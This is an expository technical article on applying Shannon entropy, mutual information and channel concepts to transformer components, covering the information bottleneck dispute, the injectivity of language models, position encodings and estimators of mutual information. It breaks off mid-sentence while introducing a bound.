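# Shannon information theory applied to the components of transformers

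## Entropy, mutual information and the parts of a transformer

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much uncertainty a random quantity has, how much of it a second quantity removes, and how fast a message can travel through a medium that garbles it. The subject began with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which set out nearly all the definitions that follow, with telegraphs, telephones and television in mind. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside these models, have adopted much of information theory's vocabulary. They write about a model's bandwidth, the channels between its layers, and sometimes the number of bits that one part of it carries.

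Shannon's quantities describe random variables, but a trained transformer is a fixed function that always gives the same output probabilities for the same text. To assign a number of bits to a part of the model, researchers must first decide what is random, and they usually choose the input. If prompts are drawn from a probability distribution (the prompt distribution), every number the model computes from them is a random variable.

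### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon began by setting meaning aside. What matters to an engineer is that the sender selects one message from a set of possible messages, and that the system has to work for all of them. His measure therefore depends on probabilities alone. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and with the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take four letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The formula gives 1.75 bits. That figure has a concrete reading: write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, and a long message needs 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, which no other code can improve on. Four equally likely letters have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. A letter that is certain has an entropy of zero.

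Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The joint uncertainty of the pair splits accordingly: H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). Knowledge of X never increases the uncertainty about Y on average, though a particular value of X can. Mutual information is the size of the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so a high value does not establish that X acts on Y. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes the same warning with its own definitions.

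Shannon's example shows why the subtraction has to take this form. A line transmits 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, so the proper deduction is H(X|Y), which is 0.081 bits per digit and leaves 919 bits a second rather than 990. Counting correct answers does not measure information in bits, since it would credit a line whose output is pure coin-flipping with 500 bits a second for the half of its digits that are right by luck.

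Both ideas extend to a third variable. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is what Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. From it follows the chain rule, which most of the later arguments about pairs of components rely on:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

Suppose Y is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. Let X₁ be the answer to "is it A or B?" and X₂ the answer to "is it A?". X₁ gives 1 bit about Y. X₂ then adds 1 bit if the letter is A or B and nothing otherwise, which averages half a bit, for a total of 1.5 bits. In the reverse order, X₂ gives 0.81 bits and X₁ adds 0.69, which is the same total divided differently. The chain rule gives the total information two variables provide about a target, but it does not determine how much of that information is redundant (available from either) or synergistic (available only from both together).

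The remaining tool is the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing cannot add information. It requires a Markov chain X → Y → Z, meaning that Z depends on X only by way of Y:

p(x,y,z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y)

If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof uses the chain rule to expand I(X;Y,Z) in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The Markov condition makes I(X;Z|Y) zero, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and the inequality follows because I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative. Equality holds when I(X;Y|Z) is zero, which means Z retains all the information Y has about X. The inequality may fail if Z also depends on X through a route that bypasses Y. Transformers have many such routes, so this limitation matters when applying the theorem to them.

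### Channels and capacity

A channel in the technical sense is a table of conditional probabilities p(y|x): the chance that y comes out when x goes in. Shannon distinguished noise from what he called distortion, where the same transmitted signal always produces the same received signal. If no two inputs lead to the same output, the receiver can undo a distortion by applying the inverse function. Noise is the harder case and the one his theory of capacity addresses. (A transformer's forward pass, taken at face value, is on the distortion side of this line.)

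Capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A channel that transmits one binary digit at a time and flips it with probability 0.11 introduces −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 bits of uncertainty, which is almost exactly 0.5 bits. If zeros and ones are equally likely at the input, the output has 1 bit of entropy, so the capacity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per use.

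This number matters because of the coding theorem. At any rate below C, the sender can encode messages so that errors are as rare as desired, but this is impossible at rates above C. So about a thousand uses of this channel are enough to send 500 bits of message nearly without error. The guarantee applies to long, cleverly encoded blocks, while a single digit sent by itself still arrives wrong 11 percent of the time.

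Capacity depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on the input distribution. If the input to the same channel is 90 percent zeros, the mutual information falls to about 0.2 bits per use, while the capacity stays at 0.5. The mutual information measured on one body of text can therefore be far below the channel's capacity.

### What happens in a forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and many models add a second vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers often use, these vectors have 768 entries. Each position then has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

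The model consists of a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, the plain sort of neural network). If hₖ stands for the residual stream at all positions after layer k, then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Σᵣ headₖ,ᵣ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where r runs over the heads of the layer and h′ₖ is the stream after the heads have made their additions. Nothing overwrites the stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far.

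Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. For every position, a head computes three short vectors by linear maps: the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights, mapped back to full width by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head does two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine where it reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and how it writes the result. Each head works in a space smaller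 than the full width, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are called neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Some newer models replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. We use "component" for any such part treated as one unit, such as a head, an MLP layer or an expert. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

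The formula leaves out normalisation, which transformers apply to the vector before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues follow the common practice of absorbing most of this step into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves a single scaling factor that depends on the input. Pure addition is therefore slightly idealised, since a large write by one component shrinks all the others when the next component reads the vector.

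The data processing inequality applies to the stream as a whole. The stream at all positions after layer k completely determines the stream at all positions after layer k+1. So for any property T of the prompt, T → hₖ → hₖ₊₁ is a Markov chain, and the information about T in the whole stream can only stay level or fall with depth. The inequality does not apply to the last position alone, because heads bring in information from earlier positions. The vector there may well hold more information about the first word of the prompt after layer 10 than after layer 2. The inequality also does not apply between individual components. An MLP in layer 9 receives the output of a given head in layer 5, but it also receives the embedding and the outputs of the other earlier components, so it can have more information about T than that head had.

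### Where the "communication channel" comes from

The idea that the residual stream is a communication channel goes back to Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who were trying to reverse engineer transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called the stream a channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. This fits Shannon's informal description of a channel in his 1948 paper, as merely the medium between transmitter and receiver.

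"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that the residual stream's dimensions act as "something like 'memory' or 'bandwidth'". What one component adds to a subspace stays there until another removes it, and components that use separate subspaces need not affect one another. With four neurons per dimension in every MLP layer, the middle of a 50-layer model has 100 neurons per dimension before it and another 100 after it. These neurons all depend on the same vector, so their messages presumably have to overlap, which the paper calls superposition. The paper also reports hints that some attention heads and neurons free up space by reading a direction and writing its negative.

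This argument has held up well as a way of thinking about the architecture, but it is not a capacity theorem. It counts dimensions and neurons without specifying noise, an input distribution or an error rate, so it does not define a maximum rate in bits. The number of bits a dimension can store also depends on how precisely its value can be read. A real number of unlimited precision could store any amount of text, while one that can only be read as "high" or "low" stores a single bit.

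Later work has mostly kept the geometric sense of the word. *Talking Heads*, a study of how two language models pass features from early layers to later ones, uses "communication channels" for small subspaces of the stream that one layer writes to and another reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every possible connection between a writing part and a reading part, some 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small. The score compares the matrix W by which one part writes with the matrix R by which the other reads:

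‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It lies between 0 and 1, and its square averages one over the number of dimensions if the two are oriented at random. Since it comes from the weights alone, no prompt enters into it. Wang describes the result as a chart of the channels that the weights permit, as opposed to the traffic on a given body of text. Mutual information would be a measure of the traffic, and a pair of components with a strong connection on the map may exchange nothing of interest on the prompts someone happens to study.

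### What a claim in bits has to specify

A head might output one of two vectors at the end of a sentence, depending on whether the sentence mentioned Mary or John first. How much information that output carries depends on the distribution of prompts, even when the weights stay the same. It carries one bit if each name comes first equally often, 0.47 bits if Mary comes first in 90 percent of the prompts, and zero bits if she always does.

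How much information an attention head provides depends on the target. A head may provide one bit about the order of the names in a prompt and none about the next token, if that token doesn't depend on the order.

The mutual information also depends on how precisely the head's output is read. A real head's output would shift slightly with every other word in the prompt, rather than taking just two values. An exact reading might identify the entire prompt, and the measured information would then far exceed what the head usefully conveys. If the reading is so coarse that it confuses the two names 11 percent of the time, the equal mixture gives half a bit, as in the earlier example.

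Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn if it knew the full joint distribution and could compute anything from it. In practice, the information may be read by a linear classifier that a researcher has trained, or by a later head that receives only a 64-dimensional projection of the stream. If that projection maps the Mary vector and the John vector to the same point, the later head gets no information from the first head, although an ideal observer would still get one bit.

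## Why exact mutual information says little about a deterministic network

An observer who can read a layer's activations to unlimited precision usually learns everything there is to learn about the input. This makes exact mutual information a poor tool for comparing one layer or one model with another, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. Fix the weights of a network, and let T = f(X) be the activations of some layer when the input is X. Anyone who has X can compute T, so H(T|X) = 0 and

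I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and f never maps two of them to the same activations. T then takes as many values as X does, with the same probabilities, so H(T) = H(X), and the mutual information between X and T is also H(X). It is therefore the same for an untrained network, the same network after training, and a network trained on scrambled labels, as long as none of them maps two inputs to the same activations. If the inputs are N different items from a data set, each equally likely, the mutual information is log₂ N bits.

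If a neuron outputs 0.500000 for one prompt and 0.500001 for another, and the two prompts are equally likely, its output carries 1 bit about which prompt came in, exactly as much as if it had output 0 and 1. Sorting the outputs into bins of width 0.1, with edges at 0.45 and 0.55, puts both values in the same bin, so the binned output carries 0 bits. Moving one edge to 0.5000005 puts the values in different bins, and the binned output carries 1 bit again.

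When the input is continuous, the mutual information can be infinite. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let T = X. The first k binary digits of T give k bits about X, and T has infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite. It is also infinite for T = tanh(X), because an invertible relabelling doesn't change mutual information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) generalizes this to networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, where I(X;T) is the constant H(X) for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. Similar degeneracies arise with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, although a ReLU layer can merge two inputs by zeroing whatever distinguished them.

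Measuring information about a label Y instead of the input X does not solve the problem by itself. If X is discrete and f is one-to-one on it, then I(Y;T) = I(Y;X), which depends only on the data. The finite case is the relevant one for language models because only finitely many token sequences fit in a context window.

### The information bottleneck dispute

This degeneracy was at the root of a long argument about how neural networks learn. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to compress a signal X into a summary T while keeping what matters for a target Y:

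minimise I(X;T) subject to I(Y;T) ≥ α

In the information bottleneck setting, the representation T may depend randomly on the input X, so I(X;T) and I(T;Y) can both vary smoothly. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that the layers of a deep network successively compress the input in this way.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then looked for the compression. They trained a small tanh network on 4,096 binary patterns of 12 digits each, with two equally common labels. After every pass through the data, they sorted each hidden neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and computed information from the binned layer T′. They plotted I(X;T′) against I(T′;Y) during training and saw two phases. In the first, which they called fitting, information about the label rose while the training loss fell. In the second, compression,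 information about the input slowly declined. They argued that compression is what lets networks generalise to new data.

The exact I(X;T) of such a network would almost surely have been 12 bits throughout training, so the quantity that fell during the compression phase was a property of the binned activations.

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU instead of tanh and 100 bins extending to the largest observed activation. The network classified about as well but showed no compression phase. They attributed the original compression to saturation, in which tanh outputs cluster near −1 and 1 and share the outermost bins. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the critique was under review that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual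 information correctly" and produced a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that both camps were tracking a quantity that cannot change in a deterministic network. They trained networks with Gaussian noise added to the output of every neuron, which makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. These noisy networks generalised about as well as ordinary ones, and compression did occur in them. It occurred because inputs with the same label moved into tight clusters during training, and the noise then made the members of a cluster hard to tell apart. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount, deterministic networks form the same kind of clusters, and the binned estimates, including those from the 2017 experiment,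 had been measuring that clustering rather than mutual information.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by rounding each neuron's output to one of 256 values during training, before passing it to the next layer. Because the rounding is part of the network, the mutual information can be computed exactly instead of estimated. On the same 4,096 patterns, averaged over 50 training runs, the output layer showed fitting and compression with both tanh and ReLU activations. Among the hidden layers, only the last one of the tanh network compressed. This supports Saxe and colleagues on the main point, since the ReLU network fitted the data well without a compression phase in its hidden layers.

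They also reran the original, unrounded experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The estimated information rose with the number of bins. For ReLU with 30 bins, the estimates violated the data processing inequality, because the estimated information about the label no longer fell steadily from layer to layer.

A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more relevant to transformers. On images of handwritten digits, a network that narrows to two neurons gave informative curves but reached only about 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks passed 95 percent, but their exact information, even with 8-bit rounding, was at its maximum everywhere except in the last layer. When a layer has enough neurons, rounding each one to 256 values merges hardly any inputs, and the layers of a language model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

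### The injectivity theorem

Whether a transformer merges prompts is less obvious than whether a tanh network does. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation discards a vector's overall scale, so both steps are many to one if their inputs can be any vectors. But *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proves that the vectors actual prompts produce almost never coincide.

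The theorem concerns the last-token state, which is the residual stream at the prompt's final position after the last layer. It applies to transformers with a finite vocabulary, a finite context window and a suitable smooth activation function. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that the model is trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same last-token state after training.

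The proof depends on the transformer being a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Matrix products, exponentials and common smooth activation functions are all real-analytic. So is normalisation, thanks to the small positive constant that implementations add under the square root. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic again. For two fixed prompts s and s′, with r(s;θ) for the last-token state of s under weights θ, the squared distance

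h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

is therefore real-analytic in θ. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. In the plane, for example, x² + y² − 1 vanishes on a circle, and a circle has no area.

We still need to show that h is not zero everywhere, and one setting of the weights with h(θ) > 0 is enough. If the two prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off all heads and MLPs and give those tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, we can do the same with the vectors for their final positions. If they differ only somewhere earlier, one head in the first layer can attend from the last position almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the content of that position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the collision sets together still have zero volume, and a random draw of the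 weights avoids them with probability one.

The collision sets still have probability zero after any finite number of training steps, because the distribution of the weights still has a density. A gradient step is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is zero only on a set without volume. Elsewhere the map is locally invertible, so it cannot collapse a region with volume into a set without volume. If the weights have a density before a step, they therefore have one after it. The same argument covers training on mini-batches in any order.

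Nikolaou and colleagues then searched real models for collisions. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted anything closer than 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway up and 0.620 apart at the end. (The paper also gives 1.274 for that last distance in a different comparison. Both values are far above the threshold.)

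A harder test took the 10 prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results pair by pair, again finding no collisions. The paper reports 343 billion pairs per model, which matches the large vocabulary of Gemma 3. By the same arithmetic, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give roughly 13 billion. These tests cover a vanishingly small fraction of possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the theorem.

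### What follows for information about any target

Let S be the prompt, R its last-token state, and Y anything that depends on R only by way of S. Y could be the next word in the original document, the language of the text or the third token of the prompt. R is a function of S, so Y → S → R is a Markov chain and the data processing inequality gives I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;S). If no two prompts share a state, S is also a function of R. Then Y → R → S is a Markov chain as well, and I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;R). Together:

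I(Y;R) = I(Y;S)

The last-token state has exactly as much information about any target as the prompt has, regardless of what the model learned.

The result also holds at each layer inside the model, as von Strauss (2025) showed in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. The head in the separating construction is in the first layer, so the exact mutual information between the prompt's first word and the vector at the last position reaches its maximum after one layer. A plot of it against depth would be flat after that. If later layers seem to add information about that word, the word has become easier to read from the vector or accounts for more of the vector's length.

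The theorem does not cover the output of an individual head, but its construction separates the two prompts within one head's output, so the same reasoning probably extends to heads. If so, two heads could each hold the whole prompt, and any division of the information between them would start with all of it shared.

Extracting the information from the states is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from left to right by trying tokens until the model reproduces the observed state at each position. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the state at every position, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

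Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the same model with a different search, also using every position. They recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly when they allowed 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 percent when they allowed 10,000 and doubled the optimisation steps. The states contained the same information in both cases, and only the amount of search differed.

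### Position encodings, and the prompts "a a" and "a a a"

The formal model in the proof adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, as GPT-2 does. The argument for prompts of different lengths uses those vectors directly. Instead of these vectors, most newer models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position and leaves the values unchanged. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) describes it as the de facto scheme in transformer language models.

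Consider a RoPE model with no start token and a prompt made of n copies of "a". Every position begins with the same vector, so a given head computes the same value vector v at every position. If αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, the head's output is

Σⱼ αⱼ v = v Σⱼ αⱼ = v

because the weights sum to 1. RoPE does make the weights uneven on such an input, as *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves, but an uneven average of identical vectors is still the same vector. The MLP treats each position separately and so keeps them identical. After the first layer all positions again share one vector, which does not depend on n, and every later layer repeats the pattern. "a a" and "a a a" therefore have the same last-token state, whatever the weights.

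Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found a closely related result while explaining, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, why models asked to repeat a word eventually drift into unrelated text. They show that if position encodings act only on queries and keys, and a fixed prefix precedes the repetitions, the last state approaches the state of the lone token as the number of repetitions grows. In LLaMA-2, the output of the first attention layer after a short prefix and 500 copies of "cat" was close to its output for a single "cat".

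RoPE is analytic, so that part of the proof still holds. The proof fails because no weight setting separates the two prompts. In von Strauss's terms, a pair that collides for all weights makes the model nowhere injective on any set of prompts that contains it.

This information loss is narrow, and a start token appears to prevent it. If a head attends equally to all positions, the start token makes up a third of the average for "a a" and a quarter for "a a a", so the two averages differ. The same head can distinguish any two prompts of different lengths, provided the start token never recurs. Experiments on counting are consistent with this. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that transformers with RoPE, or with no position encoding, failed badly at some counting tasks even within the range they had trained on, and that a start token could fix these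 failures.

The collision tests are also consistent with it. Llama, Mistral and Gemma all use RoPE, but a sample of ordinary text and code is unlikely to contain a prompt that repeats a single token. For ordinary text and code, the conclusion about information probably holds in RoPE models too, though this is an extension of the theorem.

### Finite precision

A computer stores each coordinate of the residual stream in a fixed number of bits, often 16. At that precision, a vector of 4,096 coordinates holds at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the vector can distinguish arbitrary sequences of at most about 4,200 tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Many current models accept far longer prompts. Ordinary text is much more predictable than arbitrary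 strings of tokens, so this limit may not affect the prompts people write, but a last-token state cannot identify every possible prompt if prompts can be any length.

Finite precision also weakens the theorem. The weights that a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so a theorem about "almost all weights" may not cover any model that anyone has run. Von Strauss acknowledges that gradient descent updates in floating-point arithmetic violate the assumption that training does not flatten regions, so the result that injectivity persists applies to idealised training. The evidence for actual models consists of the collision tests and the distances measured in them.

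Those distances can be turned into a tolerance. Let m be the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a set, and round every coordinate to a multiple of δ. Each of the d coordinates moves by at most δ/2, so each vector moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two vectors cannot meet if together they move less than m, which gives the condition

δ < m/√d

With d = 4,096, the square root of d is 64. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found at the end of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.620, therefore allows rounding steps of almost 0.01, while the distance of 0.001 after the first layer allows steps of only about 0.000016. These figures apply to the sampled prompts, and adding prompts could only shrink the smallest distances or leave them unchanged. Coarser rounding may still keep all the vectors apart, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

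von Strauss tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on states from a corpus of 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at 16-bit precision, none after rounding the activations to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. A 4-bit vector with 4,096 coordinates still has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values, while telling 100,000 texts apart requires fewer than 17 bits. The collisions therefore did not come from a shortage of values. The prompts' states lie close together in some directions, and coarse rounding merges the neighbours.

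Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, which is consistent with the other result. Rounding the weights changes the function slightly, but its outputs can still take finely spaced values, whereas rounding the activations erases differences between outputs the model has already computed.

### Noise, bins, projections and narrower targets

To get a number that depends on what a network has learned, researchers replace the exact activation by a cruder version of it, which is known as coarse-graining. Every coarse-graining puts a different question in place of the original one. (Estimating the new quantity from a limited sample brings errors of its own, on top of that choice.)

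With noise added to an activation, mutual information measures how well an observer could identify the input from the noisy copy. Suppose two equally likely prompts produce activations a distance D apart, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. At D = 8σ, the noisy copy carries almost the full bit needed to tell the prompts apart. At D = 2σ it carries about 0.49 bits, and the information approaches zero as D shrinks further. The result therefore depends on σ, but a trained transformer normally has no internal noise to set its value. Goldfeld and colleagues trained their networks with the noise in place, so σ was part of the model and later layers operated on the noisy activations. When an analyst adds noise only to a finished model's activations, the result describes what a hypothetical observer could learn from the noisy copy.

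Adding noise also makes the measured information depend on the scale of the activations. If we double a head's value vectors and halve the output matrix that multiplies them, the model computes the same function. The exact information in the value vectors also stays the same, but the information measured with noise of a fixed σ increases.

Binning records only which cell of a grid the activation falls into. With d coordinates and m bins each, this gives at most d·log₂ m bits. The 2017 experiment used 30 bins, which allow 4.9 bits per neuron, a real restriction for a layer of two or three neurons. In GPT-2 small, with its 768 coordinates, the maximum would be about 3,770 bits, while a sample of 10,000 different prompts has an entropy of 13.3 bits. Unless the activations cluster very tightly, nearly every prompt then falls into its own cell and the binned information returns to log₂ N, as it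 did in the wider networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. Coarser bins, or bins on a few selected coordinates, avoid this, but the result may then depend heavily on where the analyst put the edges.

A projection keeps only part of the activation, such as its component along a chosen direction. Reducing 768 numbers to one in this way usually loses no information in the exact sense. Two distinct vectors merge only if their difference is perpendicular to the chosen direction, and for a finite set of vectors almost every direction avoids this. Measuring information through a projection becomes informative about the model once noise or binning is added, because the result then depends on how far apart the prompts lie along that direction. Discrete summaries, such as the position a head attends to most, do not need added noise or binning, since many prompts naturally share a value.

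One can measure information about a narrower target than the prompt itself, such as which name came first. Narrowing the target alone still gives a constant, because an exact output that identifies the prompt also identifies the name. Combining the narrower target with a coarse reading of the outputs can distinguish components that exact information cannot. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts, two with Mary first and two with John first. One neuron outputs 0.10 and 0.11 for the Mary prompts and 0.90 and 0.91 for the John prompts. Another outputs 0.10 and 0.90 for the Mary prompts and 0.11 and 0.91 for the John prompts. The exact output of either neuron carries 2 bits about the prompt and 1 bit about the name.

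If we record only whether each output is above or below 0.5, both neurons' information about the prompt drops to 1 bit. The neuron that groups the prompts by name still carries 1 bit about the name, while the other carries none. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead gives nearly the same values. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the values would return to the exact ones, and the two neurons would look alike again.

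## Estimating information from activations, and information a limited reader can use

After choosing a noise level, a projection or a target, a researcher still has to estimate the mutual information from a sample, because the joint distribution of activation and target is unknown. They run N prompts through the model and record an activation and a target for each. If the recorded summary of the activation is discrete, such as the position a head attends to most, counting how often each combination of summary and target occurs is enough, provided there are far more prompts than combinations. Counting doesn't work for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, because they practically never repeat.

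Several of the formulas below use natural logarithms, which measure information in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.

### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator carries the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It takes N pairs (x, y), a measure of distance for x and another for y, and a small whole number k. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. For every pair, the algorithm finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour and then counts the samples whose x lies closer than that, whatever their y. This count is nₓ, and nᵧ is the same count for y. The estimate is

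I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)⟩

where ⟨·⟩ is the average over all pairs and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Take N = 10,000 and k = 100. If x and y are independent single numbers, a typical neighbourhood covers about a tenth of the samples in x and a tenth in y, since a tenth of a tenth of 10,000 is 100. Both counts are then near 1,000, and the formula gives almost zero. If y follows x so closely that every sample near in x is also near in y, both counts are about 100, and the formula gives 4.6 nats.

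Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averages zero for independent variables in every distribution they tried, but they had no proof. KSG is therefore good at detecting dependence, but much worse at measuring strong dependence, because the counts cannot fall below about k. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. With N samples, the estimate for a pair of variables never exceeds ln N by more than one nat, so 10,000 samples cannot give much more than 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. KSG therefore fails on the activations of a deterministic network with a little added noise, because they are almost a function of the input.

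Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the derivation's assumption that the probability density is constant throughout each neighbourhood. When y follows x closely, the points lie along a thin strip and most of the neighbourhood is empty. Their correction fits a tilted box to the strip. In tests on two variables with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept growing after the KSG estimate had levelled off.

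High dimension also undermines the same assumption. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance. The distances between random pairs of such vectors differ by only about 1 percent, and the nearest of 10,000 neighbours is roughly 4 percent closer than an average one, so a neighbourhood large enough to include the nearest point is almost large enough to include all the others. Two vectors that are close on average across the coordinates may also be far apart along the one direction that distinguishes Mary from John.

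In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) responded to this by compressing the vectors with an autoencoder before estimating information. An autoencoder is a network trained to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. This method works if the data have only a few degrees of freedom and the compression keeps them. But they also proved that the best linear compression, principal component analysis (PCA), can discard all of the relevant information, however much there was. For example, if one coordinate varies widely at random and a second, much smaller one records which name came first, PCA down to one dimension keeps the first coordinate and discards the second.

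### The Gaussian formula

For two vectors with a joint Gaussian distribution, the covariance matrices determine the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = ½ ln( det Σ_X · det Σ_Y / det Σ_XY )

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the two vectors, and Σ_XY is the covariance matrix of the two vectors joined end to end. For two single numbers with correlation r, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − r²), which is about r²/2 when r is small. The formula is quick to compute and doesn't require choosing k or training a network.

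The trouble is that correlations in a finite sample are never exactly zero. Consider two independent activations of 64 dimensions each, with 10,000 samples. We can remix the coordinates within each vector so that they are uncorrelated, which leaves the formula unchanged. There are then 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations between a coordinate of X and a coordinate of Y. Each has a true value of zero and a sample value whose square averages about 1/10,000. Adding r²/2 over all of them gives

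64 × 64 / 20,000 ≈ 0.2 nats ≈ 0.3 bits

from data with no mutual information at all.

The bias is proportional to the product of the two dimensions. For two 768-dimensional vectors from GPT-2 small, the same approximation gives a bias of 29 nats, or more than 42 bits, and a researcher would need over four million prompts to bring it below a tenth of a bit. With two 4,096-dimensional vectors and 8,000 prompts, the estimate is infinite, because the vectors together have more coordinates than there are prompts, so some direction in one correlates perfectly with some direction in the other by chance.

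Activations also need not be Gaussian, and when they aren't, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the information even with unlimited data. If X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and Y is a copy of X, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinity, although the true value is 1 bit. If Y is instead the product of two independent variables distributed like X, all the covariances are zero and the formula gives 0 bits, although the two variables together determine Y.

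### Bounds from a trained network

A third approach trains a network, usually called a critic, to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Let f(x,y) be any score. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality states that

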